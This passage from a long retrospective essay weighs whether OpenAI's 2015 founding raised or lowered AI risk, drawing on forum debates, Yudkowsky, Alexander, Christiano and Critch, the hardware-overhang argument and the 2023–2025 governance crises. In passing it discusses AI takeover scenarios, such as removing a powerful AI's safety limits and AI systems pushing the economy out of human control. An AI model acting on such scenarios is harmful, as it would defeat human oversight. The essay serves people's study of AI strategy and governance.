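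This is probably the strongest of the three complaints and the least connected to the founding. The founders could not have known in 2015 that OpenAI would make these discoveries, and by the time it did, it had already replaced its early enthusiasm for openness with the more cautious position in its Charter. A different OpenAI could have made the same discoveries and kept quiet about them. One user wasn't even sure GPT-3 had been harmful, because if a richer laboratory had got there first, the world might have had less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it.

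The commenter was very unsure about all of this and accepted that an arms race may have been inevitable, in which case founding OpenAI "maybe wasn't a bad thing after all". They gave OpenAI little credit for hiring safety researchers, since those people could probably have found jobs at DeepMind.

Another participant defended openness as a way to slow the race. The participant argued that a laboratory that knows its rivals will publish can spend time on safety, because it will never be more than a few weeks or months behind. The participant compared this to arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which depend on each side being able to inspect the other, and added that trust takes years to build. The commenter replied that leading developers could share information with one another when AGI was close, without sharing it with everyone else. Keeping GPT-3 private, the commenter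 said, implied only that at least one person in the world shouldn't have it, not that DeepMind couldn't be trusted.

The reply seems right about code and models. The argument for openness also applies mainly to laboratories that are behind. They can relax if the leader publishes, but the leader gives up the time that Alexander's Dr. Good needed for her tests. The point about trust is stronger, because a habit of sharing is hard to start in the final months before AGI.

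### Who should say so, and who else is to blame?

The person who started the LessWrong discussion wasn't sure it should be public. One user had once acted as though a "benevolent conspiracy" was working out which conversations would help and which would do harm. That user now believed in it less, and thought public forums were necessary because no private one kept a lasting record across several organisations. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years agreed, though such conversations had made them anxious "countless times". This person was less hopeful about discussing what technology executives thought of one another.

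Others feared that the argument would turn into a culture war, or that Yudkowsky had needlessly antagonised OpenAI and Musk, whose cooperation could be valuable. Several wanted somebody to talk to Musk privately and suggested the Future of Life Institute, which seemed closest to him. One user pointed out that Musk had left OpenAI in 2018.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 explained part of the earlier silence. People with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained in what they could say, and many, including this researcher, also had conflicts of interest. Informed critics were therefore probably underrepresented in these debates, and their absence did not necessarily mean approval.

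The researcher was replying to a writer who had asked why the community wasn't "freaking out" about OpenAI. The writer argued that if Yudkowsky was right, his verdict applied to much more than Musk. People who had popularised AI risk had helped to inspire the laboratory, and even a small share of so much harm might outweigh all the good they had done. The writer quoted Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had recently reported a similar suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of the community's concern about AI might have been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't say Nielsen was right, but thought the possibility had received too little attention.

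This conclusion is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had been warning people about AI for longer than almost anyone. A LessWrong user later claimed Yudkowsky had admitted that his main achievement was to interest many people in AI and help both laboratories come into existence, though the person who replied only vaguely remembered him saying anything like that. In another discussion, someone suggested that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it, either because they ignored the warning or because they decided they had to win to make AI safe. If that is true, the launch may have been a predictable result of the community's success, and it is harder to blame on Musk's personal failings.

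Most of the Effective Altruism Forum post was about OpenAI's recent conduct. Several of its leading safety researchers had left, and Altman had said the company was more concerned with making a good event happen than with preventing a bad one. The writer listed steps that a worried community might take:

- stop funding OpenAI, and stop advertising its jobs outside safety;
- organise Microsoft's employees to oppose the partnership;
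- get other laboratories to refuse to hire anyone still in a non-safety role at OpenAI after January 2022.

The writer didn't recommend these steps but wanted to know why nobody was taking them. All of them would have made sense for someone who thought that founding OpenAI had been a good idea and that it had since gone wrong.

### Praise for a plan

Yudkowsky also gave OpenAI credit. In August 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, and late that year Rob Bensinger wrote a post sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's "strong support" for the decision to publish it. They disagreed with the plan itself, which they described as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they thought any AGI project should have a plan, because writing one forces a laboratory to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and revise the assumptions as new information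 comes in.

They challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had any plan, even a secret one. Some readers thought MIRI should have checked this with the two laboratories before publishing. One said they would be very surprised if either had done so little strategic thinking, though the laboratories might not have set out their thinking in a clear document.

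Yudkowsky and Soares praised openness about plans, which Bostrom had also welcomed, not the openness about code that Alexander had attacked in 2015. The post allowed laboratories to keep vague any details that might help others build more powerful systems.

The praise didn't extend to the founding. In the comments, someone defending the post said that creating DeepMind and OpenAI had both been bad ideas. They didn't say that creating an AGI laboratory is always wrong, since that would mean humanity should never build AGI. This criticism differs from the one about lost cooperation, because if DeepMind was also a mistake, the world was already in trouble before December 2015 and OpenAI only made it worse.

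### Tears in 2015

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the launch in February 2023, in an interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He recalled seeing Musk at a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, which must be the one in Puerto Rico, and thinking that powerful people might finally be noticing the problem. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said. He called it "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything", but added that it may not have been literally the worst. The version of this quote that circulates on Quotewise is a little harsher.

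This leaves out a good deal. Musk's $10 million for safety research also came out of the conference, and MIRI received some of it.

According to Yudkowsky, Musk's friends had called him a Luddite for worrying about AI, and he wanted them to stop, so he chose a plan for OpenAI that sounded like openness and accelerating technology. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for this. The emails and biographies suggest a different motive, since Musk had been trying to keep AI away from Google for two years before the launch.

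Yudkowsky objected much more strongly to the plan itself. Musk had described AI as "summoning the demon", and Yudkowsky compared openness to putting a summoning circle in every household when nobody knew how to summon anything but demons. This is essentially Alexander's argument from 2015. One of the hosts asked why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, which is close to what Musk and Altman had told Levy. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew how to build a good one, and that the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody learned how.

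He also made an argument that Alexander had not. He expected any method of controlling a powerful AI to involve limits that kept it from applying all its intelligence to a task. If an AI could save the world, he argued, someone with a copy could remove the limits and use it to destroy the world. Openness would therefore remain dangerous even after a laboratory had solved the control problem, because every other user would have to choose to keep the limits in place.

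If this is right, it undermines the case for openness even in the most favourable scenario, in which AI is easy to control. It is also a problem for laboratories that keep their work secret. Yudkowsky warned that someone could steal the AI, so these laboratories would need very good security as well as good intentions.

Yudkowsky said the launch had shown him what humanity would "elect to do", and that in 2015 he did his "crying late at night" before going back to work. No known public statement of his from 2015 or 2016 confirms this, but the interview contains an explanation for his silence. He said he could now express thoughts he had held for some time, because AI had become powerful enough for others to see the danger that was obvious to him in 2015.

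Other evidence makes Yudkowsky's account more believable. In March 2016 he told Horgan that he would put AGI researchers on an island where their publications couldn't bring the world closer to its end. When Bankless asked what he would do with unlimited power for the 2020s, he again chose an island, but this time he would first shut down the world's large clusters of AI chips. These similar answers suggest that he already opposed open publication when OpenAI launched. In November 2021 Soares corrected his own launch-day post, recalling "a bunch of pessimism", which also fits Yudkowsky's account. But this was a month after Yudkowsky's tweet, so the two recollections may not be independent.

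None of this shows that the launch itself caused Yudkowsky's despair, as he remembered it, or that he believed at the time that it had ended a period of cooperation. In the interview, he mostly said that he had hoped Musk would respond well and was disappointed. That claim is more modest than the one in his tweet, and easier to believe.

### Alexander and the oil company

Alexander had changed his mind on more points than Yudkowsky had. In February 2023 OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond", in which Altman promised more caution as the company's systems approached AGI. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten by imagining a similar statement from ExxonMobil. In it, the company has listened to the world's leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat, but it will go on selling oil until then. An environmentalist might be grateful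 for the promise but would also wonder why the company had no regrets and wasn't planning to act now.

He saw an obvious difference between the two cases, because every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, while a chatbot can be harmless in itself. But chatbots like ChatGPT attract money and speed up research, which "burns timeline", leaving alignment researchers less time to work. He compared this to ExxonMobil inventing a super-oil that would put the major cities underwater by 2031, when environmentalists had been counting on solar power being ready by 2045.

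How angry people should be at OpenAI depends on how much sooner it made superintelligence likely to arrive. Alexander cited a forecast that had moved the arrival date twelve years earlier, but forecasts also change when people learn that AI was always going to be easier to build than they thought. One of his readers doubted that OpenAI had sped up AI progress by more than a year. Losing a year is serious if researchers have only eight, but it is a much weaker reason to compare OpenAI to ExxonMobil than losing twelve would be.

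Alexander then wrote that in the early 2010s, "all the alignment people" mainly wanted to avoid an AI race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. In his telling, Musk then founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave".

An early commenter quoted this passage as saying that "everyone" had wanted to avoid a race, and asked who that meant, since it certainly didn't include Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities. Alexander seems to have narrowed the claim in response. Even so, a plan shared only by people who worried about alignment could not have kept Google's competitors out of the field for long. The plan also depended on Google, which owned DeepMind and had no obvious reason to let it go slowly.

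The passage is hard to reconcile with what Alexander wrote in December 2015. He reported then that competition was already heating up and that people like Dr. Amoral were running several of the leading teams, and he treated OpenAI as a possible response to the race rather than its cause. If he was right then, there was much less of a plan for Musk to destroy. Alexander did not explain why his view of 2015 had changed, though OpenAI's later releases probably influenced it. He wrote that after Musk left, the remaining team had done almost everything it could to challenge others to a race.

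### Saving the lead for later

Alexander tried to work out why well-meaning people at OpenAI might want to go fast. He had not asked them, so he built three arguments from debates he had heard.

One argument was that careful developers should go as fast as they can for now and save their lead for later, for much the same reason that Dr. Good had saved hers. Suppose they are two years ahead of the careless developers and can use those two years at any time by slowing down. If they slow down now, alignment researchers get two more years to stop language models from saying bad words. If they wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers get two years to study systems that might invent superweapons, which is much more useful.

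Another argument concerned computing power. Alexander imagined that people could cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but not with one of 1,000, and would want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the best algorithms, an AI can get much cleverer only by using much bigger computers, which are slow to build and easy to notice. If they haven't, an AI might find better algorithms itself and improve very quickly. Doing the research on algorithms early would avoid this. This danger resembles the "hardware overhang" that Bostrom had described in 2016.

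The third argument was that a frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before anyone built a superintelligence than five months before.

Alexander found all three arguments unconvincing, mainly because nobody had managed to keep a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. Small startups soon matched its image generator. The arguments also required companies to become much more responsible just when their products became most valuable. Alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. One thought the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. A safety researcher among his readers disputed even that, because nobody yet understood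 the inner workings of much older systems.

His evidence about leads is persuasive, but it also weakens his complaint about the founding. If several companies could match OpenAI within months, some might have reached the same point without it. But they may have moved so fast only because OpenAI showed them what was possible.

He suggested releasing one AI, waiting until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could, and then releasing the next. A reader pointed out that society has not fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media, so under this plan nobody would ever release the second AI. A shorter wait would answer this objection, but a company would still need its rivals to wait.

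### A less trusting critic

By 2023 Alexander no longer made openness his main complaint. He criticised OpenAI for speeding up AI and provoking a race, as Hoffman had. These objections do not require a hard takeoff. If alignment research takes a long time, bringing superintelligence closer does harm even if AI improves gradually.

Alexander had also lost some of his trust in OpenAI's leaders. In 2015 he had hoped that they knew something he didn't. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI still hadn't given a good explanation for racing, and that he was trying to resist the conclusion that its leaders were just the kind of people who would do that. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a few months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to causes that Alexander's readers supported, and Alexander wished he had been more suspicious of a likeable man named Sam who said he was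 saving the world. The parallel is a reason to be cautious about Sam Altman, but it isn't evidence of why he and Musk founded OpenAI.

Alexander still preferred to take OpenAI's promises seriously. In its statement, OpenAI supported independent audits before new releases and said that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. He proposed thanking the company and helping it turn these promises into firm commitments, starting with the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival. OpenAI could say in advance who would decide that the condition for assisting had been met and exactly what it would do then. He left himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

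## The case for the founding, as people in the AI-risk community have made it

Alexander had to guess at OpenAI's reasons for going fast because few people there had explained them in public. An exception was Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who posted *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on LessWrong in August 2022. Hilton thought the company's leaders cared about existential risk and that OpenAI was a great place to work to reduce it. He also wrote that if he had to choose, he would probably have OpenAI slow its capabilities research, though he was very unsure.

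These views are compatible, because a safety researcher may do a lot of good at a laboratory that will carry on anyway, even if the world would be safer had nobody founded it. Hilton's post doesn't discuss whether the founders were right in 2015. Defences of the founding are rarer than defences of working at OpenAI, and most are in replies to critics.

### A race that was coming anyway

The most common defence is that other developers would have raced even without OpenAI. Hoffman's commenters made this argument in 2017, and LessWrong users made it again after Yudkowsky's 2021 tweet.

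Paul Christiano explained in the discussion of Hilton's post that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere believed the arrival of dangerous AI depended mostly on better hardware and on progress outside OpenAI. If so, who builds AI, and how, matters much more than whether one laboratory speeds it up a little. He added that these people usually worried less about alignment and more about conflict between countries. They also thought safety researchers would get little useful work done so far in advance, even if AI slowed down.

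Some evidence supports this view. In 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a language model that could search the web, and some critics considered it a dangerous new direction. But a LessWrong commenter found that Facebook had published a paper on the same idea six months earlier. Another user guessed that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and others were only about six months from releasing something similar.

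Six months may still matter, and so may the effect on everyone else. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, criticises this kind of reasoning in his retrospective, *What just happened?*, as "jumping down the slippery slope". He means that people decide an outcome is inevitable and that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a significant force in bringing it about.

Ngo's readers disagreed about what follows from this. One asked whether AI-risk researchers should also refuse to use ChatGPT. Another answered that most of these questions need only the ethics of a five-year-old, which this reader said included not founding capabilities companies. A third suggested that AI was easier to make powerful than safe. If every realistic course would have turned out about as badly, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

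Another LessWrong user disputed that AGI was inevitable, arguing that people who believed in it were driving most of the progress towards it. The user knew of no major organisation with a solid plan to build AGI other than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and thought the idea might well be abandoned if all three closed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so on this view the decision to found OpenAI in 2015 led to two of the three.

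The question would be easier to settle if we knew when Google would have scaled up its language models and released a chatbot without competition from OpenAI. Google's internal plans from those years would be better evidence than anything either side has cited. Without them, people have tried to estimate how much OpenAI sped up AI development.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his own work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT, which relied on the method, was by itself equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, or 2% to 5% of the $200 billion to $500 billion he estimated was invested each year. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka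 thought it was more like eight to sixteen. In a footnote he added long after writing the post, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Even sixteen weeks is much less than the twelve years in the forecast Alexander had cited. But the estimate covered only one product, and both men thought the new competitors that product attracted might matter at least as much as the lost time. Someone who believes a race was coming anyway also has to explain why it would have had as many competitors.

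The same defence applies to the cooperation that Yudkowsky said the launch had destroyed. Critics can answer that Hassabis at least says he would like to slow down, and that a rival makes that harder. Whether he would have slowed down without a rival depends on what Google would have allowed.

### Google on its own

OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent one company from controlling AGI. Within the AI-risk community, Christiano made the best-known version of this argument in April 2017, when he asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position. Christiano argued that if Musk expected Google to do something destructive, founding a rival could be reasonable even if it made coordination harder.

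By 2022 the worry had changed. Hilton reported that OpenAI's leaders worried that a bad actor might build AGI first and misuse it. According to an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, they didn't have DeepMind or similar laboratories in mind. This is a reason to stay ahead of a reckless government or an unknown company, but it does little to justify a second leading laboratory. If OpenAI trusted DeepMind not to misuse AGI, it could have helped DeepMind stay ahead instead.

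One of Hilton's commenters also thought OpenAI's behaviour didn't fit the worry about bad actors. The commenter wrote that a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of Hitler wouldn't send centrifuge designs to Germany, yet OpenAI kept publishing research that helped others build more powerful models. This was less true than in 2016, since OpenAI had kept GPT-3 on its own computers, but it had still published a detailed paper about the model.

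The argument about Google also conflicts with the one about an inevitable race. If many companies were going to race anyway, Google was never likely to own AGI alone, and Christiano himself called a monopoly extremely remote. A defender could reply that OpenAI was worth founding in either case, because it did little harm if a race was coming and prevented a Google monopoly if not.

This reply has the same weakness as Hoffman's argument that OpenAI did harm in both cases. If Google would have been alone without OpenAI, then OpenAI started the race by ending Google's monopoly, and its defenders must show that the race was less dangerous than the monopoly. People who expect AI to be easy to control will probably agree with the defenders, because the main danger would then be whoever owns it, while those who expect control to be difficult will worry more about developers rushing.

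Whether the founding helped by preventing a Google monopoly depends on how long Google's lead would have lasted and what Google would have done with it. If the lead would have been short, the founding made almost no difference to monopoly. If it would have been long, the answer depends on whether DeepMind's founders could have resisted Google's commercial pressure, which nobody can now observe.

### A place to work and a voice

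Other defenders, including Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant, thought safety researchers would have more influence inside a leading laboratory than outside one. After Yudkowsky's tweet, a LessWrong user wrote that OpenAI was the only organisation they knew of that was both explicitly dedicated to safety and pushing AI forward. The user thought this was an advantage because people who build AI find out whether they know what they are talking about, while safety researchers who never build anything risk losing touch with practice.

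According to Hilton, in 2022 OpenAI had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. One team advised the leadership on how to avoid existential risk, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. But Hilton's impression was that only a minority of the company's employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI.

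Hilton counted about 21% of the research staff as alignment researchers. A critic in the comments thought the equivalent of only about ten people were working full-time on safety, or about 7% of the research staff. They disagreed mainly about which projects should count. Hilton included WebGPT, which the critic considered capabilities research.

Other readers doubted that concern about safety would make much difference. One parodied the post with a version about the tobacco company Philip Morris, most of whose employees had likewise not joined to reduce the harm from smoking. Another compared OpenAI's precautions to hard hats promised by a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper, but admitted that this overstated how obvious the danger was. A third objected that Hilton had answered a weak version of the complaint about race dynamics, since critics knew that OpenAI was aware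 of them and thought it was making them worse anyway.

Christiano gave a mixed account of how much influence safety researchers had at OpenAI. He took part in informal discussions about whether WebGPT was dangerous, and he thought good arguments against the project would probably have stopped it. But he feared that in other cases OpenAI would do risky things despite quite good arguments against them. He recalled that plenty of safety-focused colleagues had objected to decisions that sped up AI. Their disagreements with the company were related to many departures, though not directly to his own.

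This is a fairly good case for working at OpenAI, at least for someone whose objections might be heard. It is a weaker case for founding OpenAI, because many of the same people could have worked on safety at DeepMind. To defend the founding this way, one would want an example of an important decision that safety staff changed at OpenAI and couldn't have changed at Google. Karnofsky and Moskovitz, who both defended Open Philanthropy's influence on OpenAI, didn't name one.

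### A warning while AI was still weak

Andrew Critch had worked at MIRI and co-founded several AI-risk organisations. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he argued that OpenAI had reduced existential risk, though he had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. He thought OpenAI's release of useful but error-prone products had let people discuss AI's dangers in concrete terms.

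Unlike Hilton, Critch explicitly compared the real world with one in which OpenAI didn't exist. He thought OpenAI's public testimony, especially to the US Congress, had helped people take AI risk seriously, and that a world without OpenAI would have lacked that help. He also liked the Charter, because OpenAI's staff and the public could use it to pressure the company. He thought critics were attacking OpenAI largely because it was so visible, and feared that their attacks would teach other companies to say less.

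A LessWrong user who set out to make the best case for OpenAI's strategy suggested that if nobody had built powerful language models for another five years, a developer with much better computers might have reached AGI on the first attempt. In that scenario, there would have been no public debate and little safety research.

Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He expected the most likely cause of extinction to be many AI systems, each obedient to its owner, that would together push the economy out of human control. His approval of OpenAI is a little surprising, since its founding added another developer. He may have thought that public awareness was worth the extra competition, but he didn't compare the two.

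In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch approved of OpenAI. He considered Microsoft's earlier support for it positive but wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models. One reader was reassured by the attention AI was getting but thought any overall judgement of OpenAI should include its decision to work with Microsoft.

A more basic objection is that weak systems may mislead people about the danger. One of Hilton's commenters argued that alignment is hard because "things look fine early on, and go wrong later". If so, a few years with a clumsy but mostly harmless chatbot might leave the public less worried. Others thought a sudden series of impressive releases in early 2023 had alarmed people, and that a slower series from Google might have gone almost unnoticed.

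This defence depends on how governments responded to the warning. If Habryka was right that ChatGPT brought dangerous AI forward by at most sixteen weeks, rules that delayed it by six months would more than make up for that. If ChatGPT also permanently increased the number of serious competitors, the rules would have to do much more to compensate.

*Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes Altman's February 2023 statement that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing its systems, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI didn't say how it would measure the harms or the benefits, so it is hard to hold it to this promise.

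The founders did not cite early warning as a reason for creating OpenAI in 2015, and they could not have known that OpenAI would make the first hugely popular chatbot. Anyone who counts ChatGPT's effect on public opinion in favour of the founding should also count OpenAI's publication of scaling laws against it, since both were unplanned.

### Using up the spare hardware

According to Christiano, OpenAI's early staff also justified faster progress as a way to avoid the danger of a hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that Bostrom had written about in 2016. Computers keep getting cheaper even if AI research slows down, so a delay makes the surplus bigger. If developers are already using most of the hardware they can afford, later progress has to wait for new chips.

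Suppose no developer can spend more than $10 billion on training an AI. A company that spends $1 billion on a dangerously capable system can use ten times as much computing power as soon as it raises the money. If the company has already spent $10 billion, it has to wait for the cost of computing to fall, and if that cost halves every two years, a tenfold increase will take more than six and a half years. Christiano compared the same two sums and thought the world would be significantly safer if training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

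Even so, by 2022 he had concluded that the argument was wrong as a reason to go faster. In the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he judged that the effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work researchers could have done if AI had progressed more slowly around 2017. But he thought it didn't outweigh the other drawbacks of going faster, including that the safety community had less time to grow.

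Growth matters because most of the work in a growing field happens near the end. If the number of safety researchers doubles every two years, about 30% of the work they do over ten years takes place in the last year. If AGI arrived a year earlier, they would lose that 30% of the work but only a tenth of the time.

In his 2023 post, Christiano used the overhang to argue that avoiding RLHF would achieve little, because the later catch-up would cancel most of the benefit. On that estimate, speeding up AI is still harmful, but much less so than it looks. Summaries of his position often omit this conclusion.

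On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hardware overhang argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They think small gains in intelligence can have sudden effects, as they did when humans overtook chimpanzees. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs that were smarter than people and thought thousands of times faster. They see a lot of room to make AI more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human needs about as much as a large light bulb.

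They also note that training an AI may take far more computing power than running it. A developer that used every available chip for training would have a large overhang as soon as training finished, meaning enough spare computing power to run many copies of the AI. This seems to mean that gradual growth in the size of training runs can't prevent a sudden increase in the number of AIs at work.

Another reply, from a LessWrong user, is that people who make the argument usually imagine a rival that will scale up recklessly at the last moment, then use this rival to justify doing the same.

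In 2023, Altman gave the overhang as a reason to move quickly, but he later set out to build far more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". That may be too strong, because OpenAI had given other justifications, and new chips don't create an overhang if developers use them immediately. But Altman could hardly rely on limited hardware to keep progress gradual while trying to build much more of it.

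OpenAI still argues that smooth progress is safer. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* answers that progress can be continuous and still be extremely fast. OpenAI expected that within a few years AI would begin to change the world more than it had changed since the 1500s, and being able to predict that change would not make it manageable.

The overhang argument would look stronger if computing power limited AI progress until AI became dangerous. It would look weaker if most of the late gains came from algorithms, or if early success persuaded investors to pay for more chips than they otherwise would have. If investors did buy more chips, going faster would have increased the supply of hardware it was meant to use up.

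### Defenders who changed their minds

In March 2026 Hilton added a note to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* saying that many of its claims were no longer true of the company and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". He had also come to think the post was somewhat less accurate in 2022 than he had believed at the time. Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, though Hilton wrote that the views were his own.

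Daniel Kokotajlo, another employee who had commented on Hilton's draft, quit in 2024. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* quotes him as saying that he gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Like Hilton's note, this is a judgement about OpenAI's leaders rather than its founding, but it weakens the defence that OpenAI was valuable because its leaders took the risk seriously.

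Ngo also criticizes the AI-risk community as a whole. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes him as writing that "we trusted OpenAI too much". His follow-up post, also called *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety.

Some of his readers now make a similar defence of Anthropic. One wrote that the company had sped up AI but had also done more good alignment research than whichever laboratory would otherwise have taken its place, and that Anthropic would probably support a pause. Ngo thinks the community is trusting Anthropic too much, just as it did OpenAI.

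## 2023 to 2026: the board crisis, safety departures and restructuring as evidence about the founding

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to overrule everyone else at the company, including its investors and chief executive. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. Many critics concluded that a charity cannot restrain a company that needs billions of dollars and can't function without its staff. If they are right, the founders' design failed, since the nonprofit was the main safeguard the founders chose in 2015.

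### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to both men and to anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back by 22 November. Of the four directors who voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

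Five months earlier, Altman had told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board had the legal power to do so, but using it now risked driving most of the staff to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the directors gave AI a 50% chance of going well under Altman, 55% under a new chief executive with the same staff, and 40% if most of the staff moved to Microsoft. Dismissing Altman would then make sense only if the staff were more than two-thirds likely to stay, which was implausible after 700 of them had signed a letter threatening to leave.

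Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, reportedly told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That follows from the Charter, which put humanity ahead of the company. The idea might also appeal to someone who thought OpenAI should never have existed, but breaking up the company in 2023 would not have undone the effects of founding it, because its researchers would have taken what they had learned to Microsoft.

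Two readers of Scott Alexander's blog later argued about whether the board should have held out. One thought that if the nonprofit insisted on its rights, the employees would quit and join a rival "ClosedAI". The other replied that the new company would lack OpenAI's technology, customers and income, and asked whether a board devoted to its mission should keep everything valuable and let the unbelievers leave. The second reader was right that such a threat would be partly a bluff at most companies, but it was less of one here because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on.

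In May 2024 Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead. Their judgement deserves some weight because they had tried to use the board's powers. It also suits them, because it blames the structure rather than their handling of the dismissal, when they told the staff almost nothing about their reasons and gave Microsoft hardly any warning.

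OpenAI hired outside lawyers to review the episode. In its summary of their findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. If so, the crisis tested whether the board could remove a chief executive, and its power to stop a dangerous project remains untested. But a board that can't remove a chief executive would probably struggle to stop a project he wanted.

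### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the control problem for superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised share. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

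This is awkward for people who had defended OpenAI as a place where safety researchers could have influence. The company had publicly promised a specific figure. If its chief scientist couldn't get it to keep that promise, a more junior researcher had little chance. The nonprofit's board could have insisted, but there is no public sign that it did.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected it to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. Vox then found his signature on company documents that authorised them. OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements and let them keep their shares.

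A charity with no shares could not have made that threat, so the terms are better evidence against the company OpenAI created in 2019 than against the laboratory its founders announced in 2015.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading laboratories, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo signed it, and so did Jacob Hilton, who had defended OpenAI's leaders two years earlier. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not change this. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, and to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

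The signatories agreed with Toner and McCauley about the structure but proposed a different remedy, in which employees would help restrain the company. That was a sensible response to November 2023, when the staff proved stronger than the board. But it depends on employees being willing to use their power for safety, and in 2023 nearly all of them used it to bring Altman back.

### What was control worth?

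In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit would only own shares in it. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn and could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, so the need for capital was now affecting OpenAI's structure as well as its decisions.

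In March 2025, Alexander described the plan on Astral Codex Ten as a purchase, in which Altman would start a new company and buy the old one from the charity. The legal question was therefore whether the charity would get a fair price. Musk and other investors had just offered $97.4 billion, which made a low price harder to justify.

Some of Alexander's readers thought no price for the nonprofit's control could be fair. One argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefited everyone, that governing a leading AI company was about the best way to do this, and that no amount of money for hospitals would serve the same purpose. Another answered that this was true only if the board had some plan for making OpenAI's work more beneficial. Since the board hadn't shown one, this reader thought it might as well take the $100 billion. That is a fair criticism of the board after 2023, but a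 weaker reason to give up control permanently, since a later board might have a plan.

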